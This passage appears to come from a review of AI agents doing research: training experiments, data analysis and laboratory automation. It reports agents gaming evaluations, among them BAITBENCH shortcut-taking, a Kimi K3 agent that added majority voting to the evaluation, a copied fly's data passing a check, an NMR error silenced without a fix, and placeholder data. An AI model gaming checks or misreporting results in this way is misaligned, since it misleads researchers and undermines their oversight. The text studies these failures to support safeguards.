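| Bound your expectations | It called a small gain a success without asking how large a gain was possible |
| Record everything | It lost results that were only in its context window |
| Verify before claiming | It derived plausible formulas that contained errors |

The rule about promises makes the agent either do what it announced or say at the start what it will leave out, but the results can still be incomplete. In the pruning study, the agent's plot for models with half their weights removed stops at 1.5 billion parameters, because the agent found removing 60% more promising and never finished the other runs. A researcher can catch such gaps by comparing the approved plan with the log files.

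The rule against manipulating the evaluation works only if the agent obeys it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three prediction tasks, each containing a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but not on a hidden one. In one task, for example, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can rely partly on looking up each user's average instead of learning a pattern that applies to new users. Seven agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs, as judged by two language models. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

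These tasks were designed to tempt agents to cheat, so 57.1% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary research, and newer models have since been released. But the rule had only a small effect, which suggests that written instructions alone are not a reliable safeguard. The effect also varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell from 62% to 38% with the rule, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

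Changing one variable at a time shows which change caused an improvement, but it can miss changes that only work together. A new optimizer often needs a different learning rate, so an agent that keeps the old rate may reject a good idea. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which OpenAI's Codex followed its instructions very strictly and never retuned the settings after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress. A better rule would treat a method and its tuning as one variable, and give the baseline the same amount of tuning.

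The rule about crashes prevents false negatives. One Berlin agent ran out of memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale", but the cause was one unnecessarily large matrix. In another Berlin project, about storing a model's weights at lower precision, a bug produced a perplexity of 437. The agent found and fixed the bug and got 9.22, which became the project's best result.

A perplexity of 437 is obviously wrong, but many bugs only make a result slightly worse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Meta in which an agent built a benchmark of such bugs from the histories of widely used machine-learning libraries. Each bug lets training finish normally but lowers the score. Bugs that make a result look better are probably even more likely to go unfixed, because the rule sends the agent back to its code only after a failure.

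The rule about tiers lets the agent use small runs to catch bugs but not to draw conclusions. In the pruning study, several extensions of the correction had no effect on small models but lowered perplexity by 7–11% for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. An agent that trusted the small runs would have dropped these extensions. But the rule doesn't determine how large a full evaluation needs to be, and the optimizer study's full evaluation used a model with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters.

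Zimmer and colleagues report that their agents behaved better with these rules, but they did not run the same projects with individual rules removed. Instruction files have also had only a weak effect in software projects, so some of the rules may do little to change an agent's behaviour. They still give a researcher a good list of things to check when reviewing a run.

### A controller in charge

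The Berlin framework has a single main agent, but other systems coordinate several. *Build Your Personalized Research Group* (Li, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system with a manager agent that reads each specialist agent's report and decides what should happen next. The specialists share files as well as messages, because details get lost when agents repeatedly summarise each other's work.

The Agentic Scientist, which the company Sakana AI released in October 2026 as a successor to The AI Scientist, separates the roles more strictly. A controller runs several workers in parallel, and each worker uses two agents in turn. The ideation agent, which can't run experiments, reads the earlier results and writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist of conditions the experiment must meet. The execution agent then carries out the plan with a fixed number of evaluations. Writing the hypothesis down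 first makes it harder to invent one afterwards to fit the result.

The checklist can rule out solutions that score well but don't serve the project's purpose. In a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual training method, the researchers wrote a condition that banned hidden uses of it. But the system checks these conditions separately from deciding whether a program becomes the worker's new best, so a program can become the new best without meeting all of them if it passes the evaluator's own correctness check and scores higher.

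Lange and colleagues tested parts of the system on a task with a clear score, which was to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In the best run, accuracy rose from about 53% to 72% on the validation data, which the agents used to compare ideas. On test data that the agents couldn't access, the best programs reached up to 68%, compared with 48% for the original. The gain of about 20 points therefore carried over to the test data, although one of the winning programs used such aggressive settings that training sometimes failed when the researchers repeated it.

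Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. When the researchers stopped workers from seeing each other's results, progress was slower, but the final scores did not differ significantly. The researchers ran each version only three times and the results varied a lot, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

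The same task exposed a serious gap in the automatic checks. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the evaluation so that the trained model answered each validation question several times and took a majority vote, which raises the score without improving the training. The agent had been told to improve the training, but neither the instructions nor the checklist required it to leave the evaluation unchanged. The programs passed the automatic checks, and the researchers found the problem only when they audited the runs by hand.

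### A team without a controller

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system with no central controller. By default, it has three analyst agents, which study past results and propose experiments, and six experiment agents, which run them. The agents discuss ideas on a shared forum, form teams around the promising ones and reorganise when progress stalls. They share the current best program, a log of every result and a list of dead ends.

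AutoScientists also guards against lucky results. Training the same program with different random seeds gives slightly different scores, and the system estimates the size of this noise, σ. The system accepts a new program if it beats the current best by more than 2σ. If it wins by less, the agent runs it again with another seed and accepts it only if it wins again. The Agentic Scientist accepts any higher score, so it is more likely to build on a lucky result.

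Gao and colleagues removed the parts one at a time on four tasks to find out which ones mattered. The first three are biomedical prediction tasks, where higher scores are better. The last is to train a small language model well in five minutes. Its score measures prediction error in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Removed | Heart-related drug side effect | Cell communication | Drug binding in blood | Language model |
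|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.9777 |
| Analysts | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 | 0.9817 |
| Comments between agents | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 | 0.9814 |
| Freedom to form and change teams | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 | 0.9833 |
| Comments and all shared records | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 | 0.9833 |

The full system scored best on every task, and a different part mattered most on each of the biomedical tasks. However, each version with a part removed ran only once per task, and the full system's scores varied between runs. On the side-effect task, its three runs scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862. They averaged 0.853, the same as the agents scored when they shared nothing. The evidence is stronger on the language-model task, where three runs of the full system scored between 0.9777 and 0.9795 and every version with a part removed did worse than all three.

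Sharing records seems to help agents avoid duplicating work. The logs show that when six agents worked on the language model without shared records, five of them discovered the same first improvement independently, and the duplicated work used about a third of the budget.

The comparison with a single agent is less clear. AutoScientists brought the language model's score down to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single agent running autoresearch needed 65. After 50 experiments, the single agent had reached 0.9790, within the range of AutoScientists' three runs. After 83, it had reached 0.9773, slightly better than the team's 0.9777 after 71. When both started from a program that AutoScientists had already improved, however, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found none in 100. The team therefore seems to have been faster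 at first, and more useful after the obvious ideas had been tried.

Larger teams weren't always better. Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the team of 14 never did best. On a protein task, the score fell steadily from 0.874 with two agents to 0.506 with 14. Teams also use more tokens than a single agent. A researcher could reasonably start with one or two agents and a shared record of failures, and add more when the agents begin to run out of different ideas.

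### Limits, test data and spot checks

The most important protection is test data that the agent can't reach. In BAITBENCH, the program that calculated the score was read-only, but the agents could still read the answers in the public test set. Prasad and colleagues could measure the false gains because they kept a second test set hidden. The Agentic Scientist likewise uses separate data for the search and for the final evaluation.

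Hidden data also protects against results that look good only by chance. On the AutoScientists language-model task, σ is about 0.0007. If an agent tried 40 changes that made no real difference, the best of them would look about 0.0015 better than the baseline on average. If the baseline's own score was typical, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one useless change passed the 2σ threshold without a second run. A final test on new data, with several new seeds, would usually show that the change was useless. But if the researcher sends the agent back to work after a disappointing final test, that data becomes part of the search, and the next final test needs new data.

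A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command, but it does not make an experiment valid. Every change to the evaluation that the Berlin and Sakana researchers describe could have happened inside a perfectly secure sandbox. The evaluation program therefore needs its own protection. The safest arrangement is to run the final evaluation outside the sandbox, on a clean copy of the agent's code, after the agent has finished its quick check, short trial and full run.

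Budget limits should cover computing time, tokens and the number of evaluations, since every extra evaluation is another chance to get a good score by luck. The time limit on each run also affects which ideas score best. In one AutoScientists run, the largest improvement came from halving the amount of text the model processes before each update, probably because this allowed more updates in five minutes. The same change might not help a model that trains for a week, so a researcher should retest the best-scoring ideas closer to the intended scale.

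Knowing when to stop is harder. In AutoScientists, ten experiments without an improvement can prompt the agents to rethink their plans. Stopping at that point would sometimes save a lot of money. One run using Codex found its best result by experiment 19, then did 81 more experiments without improving on it. But another run made one of its largest gains at experiment 43. A series of failures is therefore a better reason to have a person check the run than to stop it automatically. An estimate of the best possible result, like the one in the pruning study, gives a firmer reason to stop because it shows how much improvement is still possible.

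The experiments at Meta give some evidence that it helps for a person to review and guide an agent's work during a run. Li and colleagues let an agent develop its benchmark of silent bugs for five rounds, then split the run into two branches. A person reviewed the results and told the agent what to do next in one branch, while the agent continued alone in the other. The guided branch produced a harder benchmark, which was the aim. This was a single comparison on an open-ended task, where a person's judgement probably helps more than it would in tuning an optimizer.

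Nobody can read all the code from 40 experiments, but a few checks cover most of the risk. The researcher should first compare the winning program with the original line by line, starting with anything that affects the data, the evaluation or how the model produces its answers. That comparison would have revealed the majority voting in the Sakana runs. Next, the researcher should check the experiment with the largest gain, since a bug may have caused it. The code for one or two ideas the agent rejected is also worth reading, because a bug can hide a good idea and nobody else is likely to check.

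## Analysing data

Agents can clean a dataset, fit models to it and draw the plots in minutes. When agents train models, they get a score after every run, but they usually have no such guide when they analyse measurements, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A bad analysis can produce a number that looks as reasonable as one from a good analysis, so the researcher has to check how the agent reached a result to know whether it means anything.

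### The fly that stood for the group

In the fruit-fly test that Passi and Singh observed, an agent used one fly to represent a whole group and still passed the automatic check. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame of a video recorded while a small LED turned on and off. The laboratory's rule is "compute per fly, then average", but the agent picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and duplicated its data for the rest. The output file looked tidy, and the team thought the agent had succeeded until they reviewed its steps.

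To illustrate what the agent discarded, suppose five flies speed up by 4, 6, 5, 9 and 1 mm/s when the light comes on.

| | Expected analysis | Third fly copied |
|---|---|---|
| Increases in speed (mm/s) | 4, 6, 5, 9, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.9 | 0 |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.3 | 0 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of flies. It estimates how much the mean would vary if the laboratory repeated the experiment with other flies. In the expected analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 mm/s, so the light probably speeds flies up, but by an uncertain amount. In the copied version, the standard error is zero, which would mean that the effect is exactly 5 mm/s. But the agent has measured only one fly, which gives no information about how much flies differ, so the analysis can't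 support any claim about flies in general.

The agent also got the correct mean by luck. It would have reported 9 if it had copied the fourth fly, or 1 if it had copied the fifth. A check that also tested the standard error would have caught the mistake whichever fly the agent copied.

Agents can also make results look more precise than they are by reporting statistics that the data are too thin to support. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that compared company ratings from eight providers but had found only 17 ratings of five companies. Some pairs of providers had only two companies in common, and for several of these pairs the agent reported correlations of exactly 1 or −1. Any two points lie on a straight line, so those correlations contain no information. The agent then resampled its five companies many times to calculate a confidence interval, which looked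 precise but couldn't make up for the companies it had no data on.

### A shift of one frame

In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent has to label a walking fly's leg as planted on the ground or swinging. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every frame. The agent converts position to velocity, smooths out the noise, and labels the leg as planted when its velocity is below 20 and swinging when it is above 20. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also needs a file that records when it walks.

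The lead researcher first checks a plot of the left and right front leg tips over about two seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something went wrong in an earlier step.

The researcher also described an error that this plot can't reveal. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent passes frame numbers between them without converting, every label moves by one frame. The code still runs without errors, the legs still alternate, and the walking periods still appear in roughly the right places.

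How much a one-frame shift matters depends on the research question. If a leg switches between planted and swinging every ten frames, for example, the shift makes about a tenth of the labels wrong but barely changes the total time the leg is measured as being on the ground. But a study of whether a nerve cell fires just before or just after the leg lifts could get the order backwards. The simplest test is to put a marker at a known frame, pass it through both programs and see whether it comes out at the same frame.

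### Does execution contain judgement?

These cases make it harder to maintain that an agent analysing data only carries out instructions, while the researcher supplies the scientific judgement. The argument for that view is that the work is routine once someone has chosen the method. Two competent analysts told to "compute per fly, then average" should get the same numbers. On this view, the copied fly was simply a bug. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for biological data analysis, assumes a similar division of labour, in which the scientist chooses the question and the general methods and the agent implements them.

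The objection is that a method rarely settles every decision. Passi and Singh point out that a published paper may say only that researchers "cleaned the data" or "removed outliers", though each phrase can cover several decisions that affect the result. Suppose that, for half of the video, the tracking software lost the fly that sped up by 9 mm/s. Leaving that fly out lowers the average increase from 5 mm/s to 4 mm/s. Leaving out instead the fly that sped up by only 1 mm/s, perhaps because it looked unhealthy, raises the average to 6 mm/s. Either exclusion takes one line of code, and somebody has to decide whether it is justified.

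Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much such decisions can change a result. They gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Some agents received a short statement of pro-immigration views and others a statement of anti-immigration views, but all received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

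The two groups of agents tended to reach opposite conclusions. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes, so the agents' choices alone could produce a gap. For example, models using the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while models using new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Both measures are reasonable, but agents more often tried the one that suited their assigned view.

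Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. However, the reviewers read structured summaries instead of the code, and the human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly. Passing review therefore shows that reviewers saw no serious fault in the summary, but the analysis could still be unsound. The analysis with the copied fly might well have passed too if the agent had written in its summary that it averaged across flies.

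Defenders of the routine view can reply that researchers can fix these choices before anyone sees the results, then check that the agent followed them. This works well for the flies, where a plan can require, say, good tracking in at least 80% of frames, and a program can check that the output has one row per fly. But a partial plan may not help much. When Miao and colleagues specified in advance which quantity the agents should estimate, the gaps between agents with opposing views stayed similar, presumably because the agents could still choose the sample, the controls and the model.

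A researcher can make most of the judgements in an analysis beforehand, but the agent will decide whatever the plan leaves open. In a well-understood experiment that may be almost nothing, and it is fair to say the agent is executing the plan. But in an open-ended search through a new dataset, the agent may make nearly all the judgements, and they become part of the result whether or not the researcher meant to delegate them.

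### How much the choices matter

Because agents can record every model they try, researchers can now estimate how unusual a reported result is among the reasonable alternatives. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value:

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review. If 2% of these analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.04. An m-value measures how far the result depends on an unusual choice of analysis, with the data held fixed, whereas a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, with the analysis held fixed.

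For the immigration question, 71% of the 4,392 analyses that passed review gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis. The choice of method therefore added more uncertainty than the choice of survey respondents, but an ordinary confidence interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of respondents. Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had picked reasonable analyses at random.

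Producing the full set of alternatives cost about $100, so a research group could do this routinely. A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, since an expert may have a good reason for using an unusual method. The m-value also depends on which analyses the agents generate. It is most useful as a reason to ask why the researcher chose that analysis.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, a system built by Edison Scientific, analyses data with much less direction. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos then alternates for up to 12 hours between analysing data and searching the literature. Its agents share what they find through a structured record, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the system's reports cites a paper or the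 code behind it.

To measure Kosmos's accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts repeated analyses or searched the literature themselves, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The percentages match 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. The figure for interpretation is the least certain, because with only 19 statements the true rate could easily be anywhere between about 36% and 77%. Even so, the order is what we would expect if agents are better at calculating than at judging what a calculation means. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on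 about 25 claims, so at 79% accuracy about five of them would be wrong.

An AI agent can calculate correctly and still draw too strong a conclusion. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, and its estimates for the 15 most important chemicals almost exactly matched an unpublished human analysis. It concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out the possibility that it was also making them from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present, and ruling that out would require measuring how fast the brain was making them.

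An agent can also misread the data before it calculates anything. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a Stanford geneticist who gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. Pooling two different groups can hide a pattern, for instance if a measurement rises in one and falls in the other. The mistake would not have produced an error message, and it came to light because the geneticist knew what the column was for. After the geneticist corrected the mistake, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed.

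Kosmos's findings also depend on decisions people make before it starts. In three of the projects, preliminary runs gave different results depending on how the team had prepared the data. Mitchener and colleagues warn that the wording of the objective affects what Kosmos investigates, and that separate runs may produce different findings.

### Benchmarks with real data

Koch and colleagues, who also work at Edison Scientific, tested whether agents can carry out an analysis when given the method. For each of 20 published biology studies, they gave agents the raw data, the research objective, and instructions on which tools, settings and filters to use. The agents had to recreate 138 result files, such as tables of gene activity. A file passed if its similarity score against the published version was at least 0.8, a threshold based on experts' opinions of how similar a file must be to keep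 the main biological meaning.

In August 2026 the best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files in an average task, and three others were within two percentage points. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Agents scored 10% on tasks with more than 100 GB of raw data and 36% on tasks with less.

Long chains of analysis were also harder, but success did not fall steadily with length. Agents reproduced 30% of files one step from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. If errors simply built up, agents should have done best on the first group. Perhaps processing raw data is unusually hard, and small errors in it have little effect on some later results.

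The 48% probably understates how many of the files a scientist could use. The files that experts considered faithful had an average score of 0.8, so some must have fallen below the threshold. Claude Opus 5 also lost marks for formatting some files incorrectly, and developers have released stronger models since August. But these agents failed about half the time despite detailed instructions, so agreeing on a method does not guarantee that an agent will carry it out.

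Some of the failures would be easy to notice, since the worst attempts often stopped early or kept repeating a step that didn't work. But the worst attempts were also more likely to contain synthetic or placeholder data, which a researcher could mistake for real results.

*BIABench* (2026) covers 16 tasks from published studies that analysed biological images. Scores varied more between repeated runs of the same agent than between different agents, and detailed expert instructions did not eliminate this variation. Researchers without the correct answer could not tell a good run from a bad one by the time the agent had spent or by a score for its working process. One good result is therefore weak evidence that the same agent will analyse the next set of images correctly.

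Agents can also find effects that don't exist. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested them on data with no real relationship between the variables. Most of the false positives occurred because agents either took a high p-value as strong evidence, when it means the evidence is weak, or tried several models and believed the most significant one. If an agent runs ten independent tests on pure noise, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05.

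### Overseeing an analysis

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that someone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. Even a correct result may be unusable if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it.

Most of this is easier to arrange before the run. The plan should define what counts as one observation (a fly, not a frame), the order of averaging, the rules for exclusions and missing values, and how to calculate uncertainty. It should also explain every column in the data, which might have prevented Kosmos's mistake. The agent should save a table with one row per fly and a list of everything it removed and why. If it faces a choice the plan doesn't cover, it should stop and ask, or run the analysis both ways and report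 both results.

The researcher should also choose one or two plots in advance and know what they should look like. For the speed experiment, a good plot has one line per fly, joining its speed with the light off to its speed with the light on. If the agent had copied one fly's data, the five lines would overlap and look like one. For the leg movements, the plot of alternating legs reveals large errors, while the marker test detects the one-frame shift. A separate script should draw the plots from the original data and the agent's saved tables, because an agent that has misunderstood the data may draw a convincing but wrong plot.

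Rerunning the analysis in fresh sessions shows whether the result is stable. If five runs give five different answers, either the plan left too much open or the agent is unreliable on this task. Agreement between runs is less informative, because every run may misread the same column. Another useful check is to run the agent on a few shuffled copies of the data, where it should find nothing. If it reports an effect in a third of them, a positive result on the real data is weak evidence.

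*Inference after coding agents* (2026) develops a more formal version of this idea. Its method reruns both the agent's work and the resulting analysis on random parts of the dataset to estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable. It can then correct the reported statistics for that tendency. Agents sometimes warn about selective reporting without being asked, but these warnings give no statistical guarantee.

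Important results, such as the main claim of a paper or the reason for an expensive experiment, need an independent analysis. Another person, or a different agent under another person's direction, should start from the raw data without seeing the first analysis. A human reanalysis of this kind reduced Robin's estimate of ripasudil's effect from 7.5-fold to 1.75-fold.

Testing a finding on new data is a stronger check, because it can also reveal that a pattern exists only in the original sample. When Kosmos found that certain protective genes become less active in the brain cells of ageing mice, Mitchener and colleagues checked another group's dataset and found the same trend, though smaller. According to Edison Scientific's *Expanding Kosmos data access capabilities*, Kosmos can now find public datasets and test its findings against them itself. That saves work, but an agent with many datasets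 to choose from could settle on one that supports its finding, so the researcher should choose the dataset before anyone has seen what it shows.

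## Planning and running laboratory experiments

People or machines have to carry out a laboratory experiment before it produces any data. An agent can write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, in minutes, but getting a result from it can take days and use up materials, and success may depend on details that nobody wrote down.

### From protocol to result

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows how many steps lie in between. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how the model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The aim was to make the protein as cheaply as possible. Each design went through seven steps:

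1. GPT-5 wrote a file listing the ingredients for each reaction on a plate with 384 small wells.
2. A program checked the file against fixed rules, such as the permitted volumes and the number of repeats.
3. Other software turned the file into instructions for Ginkgo's robots, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written.
4. People prepared the ingredients and loaded them.
5. Robots mixed the reactions and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours.
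6. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed, and software converted the brightness into grams of protein per litre.
7. GPT-5 read the results and designed the next plates.

Errors at different steps of an experiment can produce the same result. In one design, GPT-5's code converted volumes incorrectly, so the wells received glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients GPT-5 was supposed to add. The plate produced no protein, but a bad batch of bacterial extract could have caused the same result.

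Such errors were rare. GPT-5 designed 480 plates over six months, and after running them the team found basic design flaws in only two. The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the previous record. GPT-5 was only partly responsible, because the biggest improvement came when the team gave it internet access and a paper describing that record, and also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. R&D World reports that Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

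Laboratories now divide experimental work with agents in three ways. The agent can just write the plan, watch a person carry it out and give advice, or send instructions to robots.

### The agent plans and a person does the work

Jure Leskovec's group at Stanford developed Biomni, a biology agent with access to databases and dozens of research tools. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* describes Biomni's move to a startup, Phylo, in September 2025. In a July 2026 test, researchers asked Biomni to plan the insertion of a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

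According to 张, Biomni chose the sequence to insert, worked out how to assemble the fragments, planned how to grow the bacteria, and specified a test of whether the insertion had worked. Phylo's co-founder Yuanhao Qu said Biomni had completed the whole process. Biomni did none of the bench work, so the exercise shows that it can write a complete plan but doesn't show whether the plan would succeed.

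*A Research Agent for All Biology* reports an earlier evaluation in which experts rated Biomni's protocols for this type of work at about 4.5 out of 5 across ten tests. Protocols by human experts scored about the same, and those by trainees scored lower. But experts reading a protocol can miss problems that only appear when the experiment is run. A DNA synthesis laboratory did produce the sequence from one of the protocols, which physically tested one part of that plan.

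### The agent watches and advises

LabOS, a system from Stanford, Princeton and other groups, monitors experiments as researchers carry them out (Cong, Smerkous et al., *LabOS*, 2025). The researcher wears smart glasses that send video to a server in clips of 5 to 10 seconds. A model that can interpret images compares the clips with the written protocol. The glasses then display the next step, or a warning if, for example, the researcher breaks sterile technique or incubates a sample for the wrong time.

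General-purpose models were poor at interpreting laboratory videos in 2025. On a collection of more than 200 videos, the best scored 2.86 out of 5 for describing the procedure, and leading models scored about 2 for identifying errors. Cong and colleagues trained their own model on laboratory videos, and its largest version detected errors with over 90% accuracy on videos it had not seen. That figure doesn't measure how often the model would interrupt someone who is working correctly. Two hours of work contain about a thousand clips, so false alarms on 1% of them would mean about ten interruptions, and the researcher might start to ignore the warnings.

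The team also used LabOS to look for a drug target. Researchers had switched on various genes in melanoma cells and exposed the cells to natural killer cells, which are immune cells that attack tumours. LabOS analysed the results and moved the gene CEACAM6 from low on the list of candidates to the top, identifying it as one that helps tumour cells survive. When the researchers activated that gene on its own, the tumour cells became more resistant to the natural killer cells.

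To confirm the gene's role, the team also engineered melanoma cells that make more of the CEACAM6 protein. LabOS recorded experts doing this, then used the recordings to guide junior scientists, who achieved over 80% efficiency. The result is encouraging, but Cong and colleagues report no comparison with junior scientists working without the glasses, so it is unclear how much the guidance helped.

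A camera can also watch a room for mistakes. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how AI could help scientists with physical tasks, describes a biologist whose labmate left an incubator door open. The mistake ended the experiment and delayed their work for weeks. Detecting an open door is much easier than judging someone's technique, so alarms for such mistakes may be useful sooner than full coaching.

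### The agent sends instructions to robots

In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to RoboChem-Flex, a robotic platform that pumps small amounts of chemicals through a lit reactor and measures the product. The agent's task was to improve a known reaction's yield, the share of the starting material that becomes the intended product. It could vary seven settings, including the catalyst, the light intensity and the reaction time.

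The agent chose the first six experiments, which were varied, then wrote a program to choose the rest by Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the yield for untried settings, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks an experiment that is likely either to give a high yield or to improve the model. It ran this loop by itself and alerted the agent when something needed interpretation.

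Over five days and eight hours in July 2026, the best yield rose from 30% in the first six experiments to 58.8% after 23 valid experiments. The operators sent the agent 69 messages, or three per valid experiment. Some only asked for a plot or an explanation, so this count overstates how often the agent needed help. The count also leaves out physical work, such as preparing the hardware, which stopped the platform for almost two days.

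At least one of the messages was essential. The platform measured the product by NMR, which identifies molecules by how their atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The product contains fluorine and needed a fluorine protocol, but the agent had left the default protocol selected. The instrument rejected the first run because the default protocol didn't accept the chosen measurement time, so the agent changed the time. An operator then noticed the wrong protocol and told the agent to correct it and restore the original time.

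The agent had removed the error message without fixing its cause. With the new time and the wrong protocol, the instrument might have reported no product in every run. The agent's program would have stopped only after five such results in a row, wasting about five hours. If the wrong setting had produced believable yields instead of zeros, that rule would not have stopped the program.

A campaign directed by people on the same platform reached a yield of 70.9% in 50 experiments, and 63.9% for the same spending on consumables as the agent's campaign. Both yields were higher than the agent's. The agent's campaign used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less overall, including about $110 for the AI models.

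Some robotic laboratories need people to deal with routine faults. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

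### Why laboratory work lags behind computation

The first reason is time. The Berlin optimizer agent ran more than 40 experiments in about twenty hours, which is how long a single reaction usually took at Ginkgo. Ginkgo made up for this by testing thousands of mixtures at once, but GPT-5 still had only six rounds in six months, so it had few chances to build on what it learned.

Materials and equipment also vary. In Ginkgo's early plates, the standard deviation among repeats of the same mixture was often more than 40% of their average. With a standard deviation of 40% and four repeats, the standard error of a mixture's average is 40% / √4, or 20%. The standard error of the difference between two mixtures is √(20² + 20²), or about 28%. A mixture that is really 25% better than another would therefore look worse about one time in five.

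GPT-5 pointed out this variation in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff adjusted several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation fell to 17%. At that level, the better mixture would look worse only about one time in 50. Getting the same precision from the original set-up would have taken more than five times as many repeats.

Some bench skill is also unwritten. Cong and colleagues note that in cell engineering, small differences in timing, handling or the judgement of a cell's condition can greatly change the outcome. A protocol may include an instruction to continue when the cells look healthy, but an experienced biologist knows what healthy cells look like from having seen many cultures fail. An agent that has learned mainly from written protocols has little access to this knowledge. Video can capture some of it, but may not show why an expert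 took a particular step.

An agent can't undo a failed laboratory run the way it can restore the previous version of a broken program. The sample may be lost, and residue from the failure can contaminate the next run. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out that a robot's recovery from a fault is useful only if the sample's identity, its contamination status and the later measurements are still acceptable. One robotic system it discusses scored 97.5% on 200 deliberately introduced test cases, but that score measures how well the system inspected and reasoned about problems, not whether it could physically fix them.

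### King's objection to complete-looking protocols

King, who built the robot scientists Adam and Eve, argues that AI-written protocols look complete but are often unreliable. 张 reports that King compares them to a soufflé recipe, which an inexperienced cook can follow and still fail. Someone still has to use judgement and work out what went wrong. Robin's developers accept part of this criticism. AACR reports that they don't think their system can write executable protocols precisely enough.

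An agent may not need a correct protocol at the start if it can learn from experimental results. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a model that used laboratory feedback to revise a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, with each cycle taking one or two days. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) reports a more demanding example, in which agents designed short DNA strands to bind to particular targets. Tests showed that many of the strands also bound to other things. The agents found the cause in the raw sequencing data and switched to strands with different structures.

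The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了*, reports on a Google project in which researchers described their home-built furnace to a Gemini model and asked it for recipes to grow three ultrathin semiconductors. All three recipes worked on the first attempt, and at least five repeats confirmed the results. The researchers had never grown two of these materials in that furnace, so in this case the model's recipes were reliable without trial and error.

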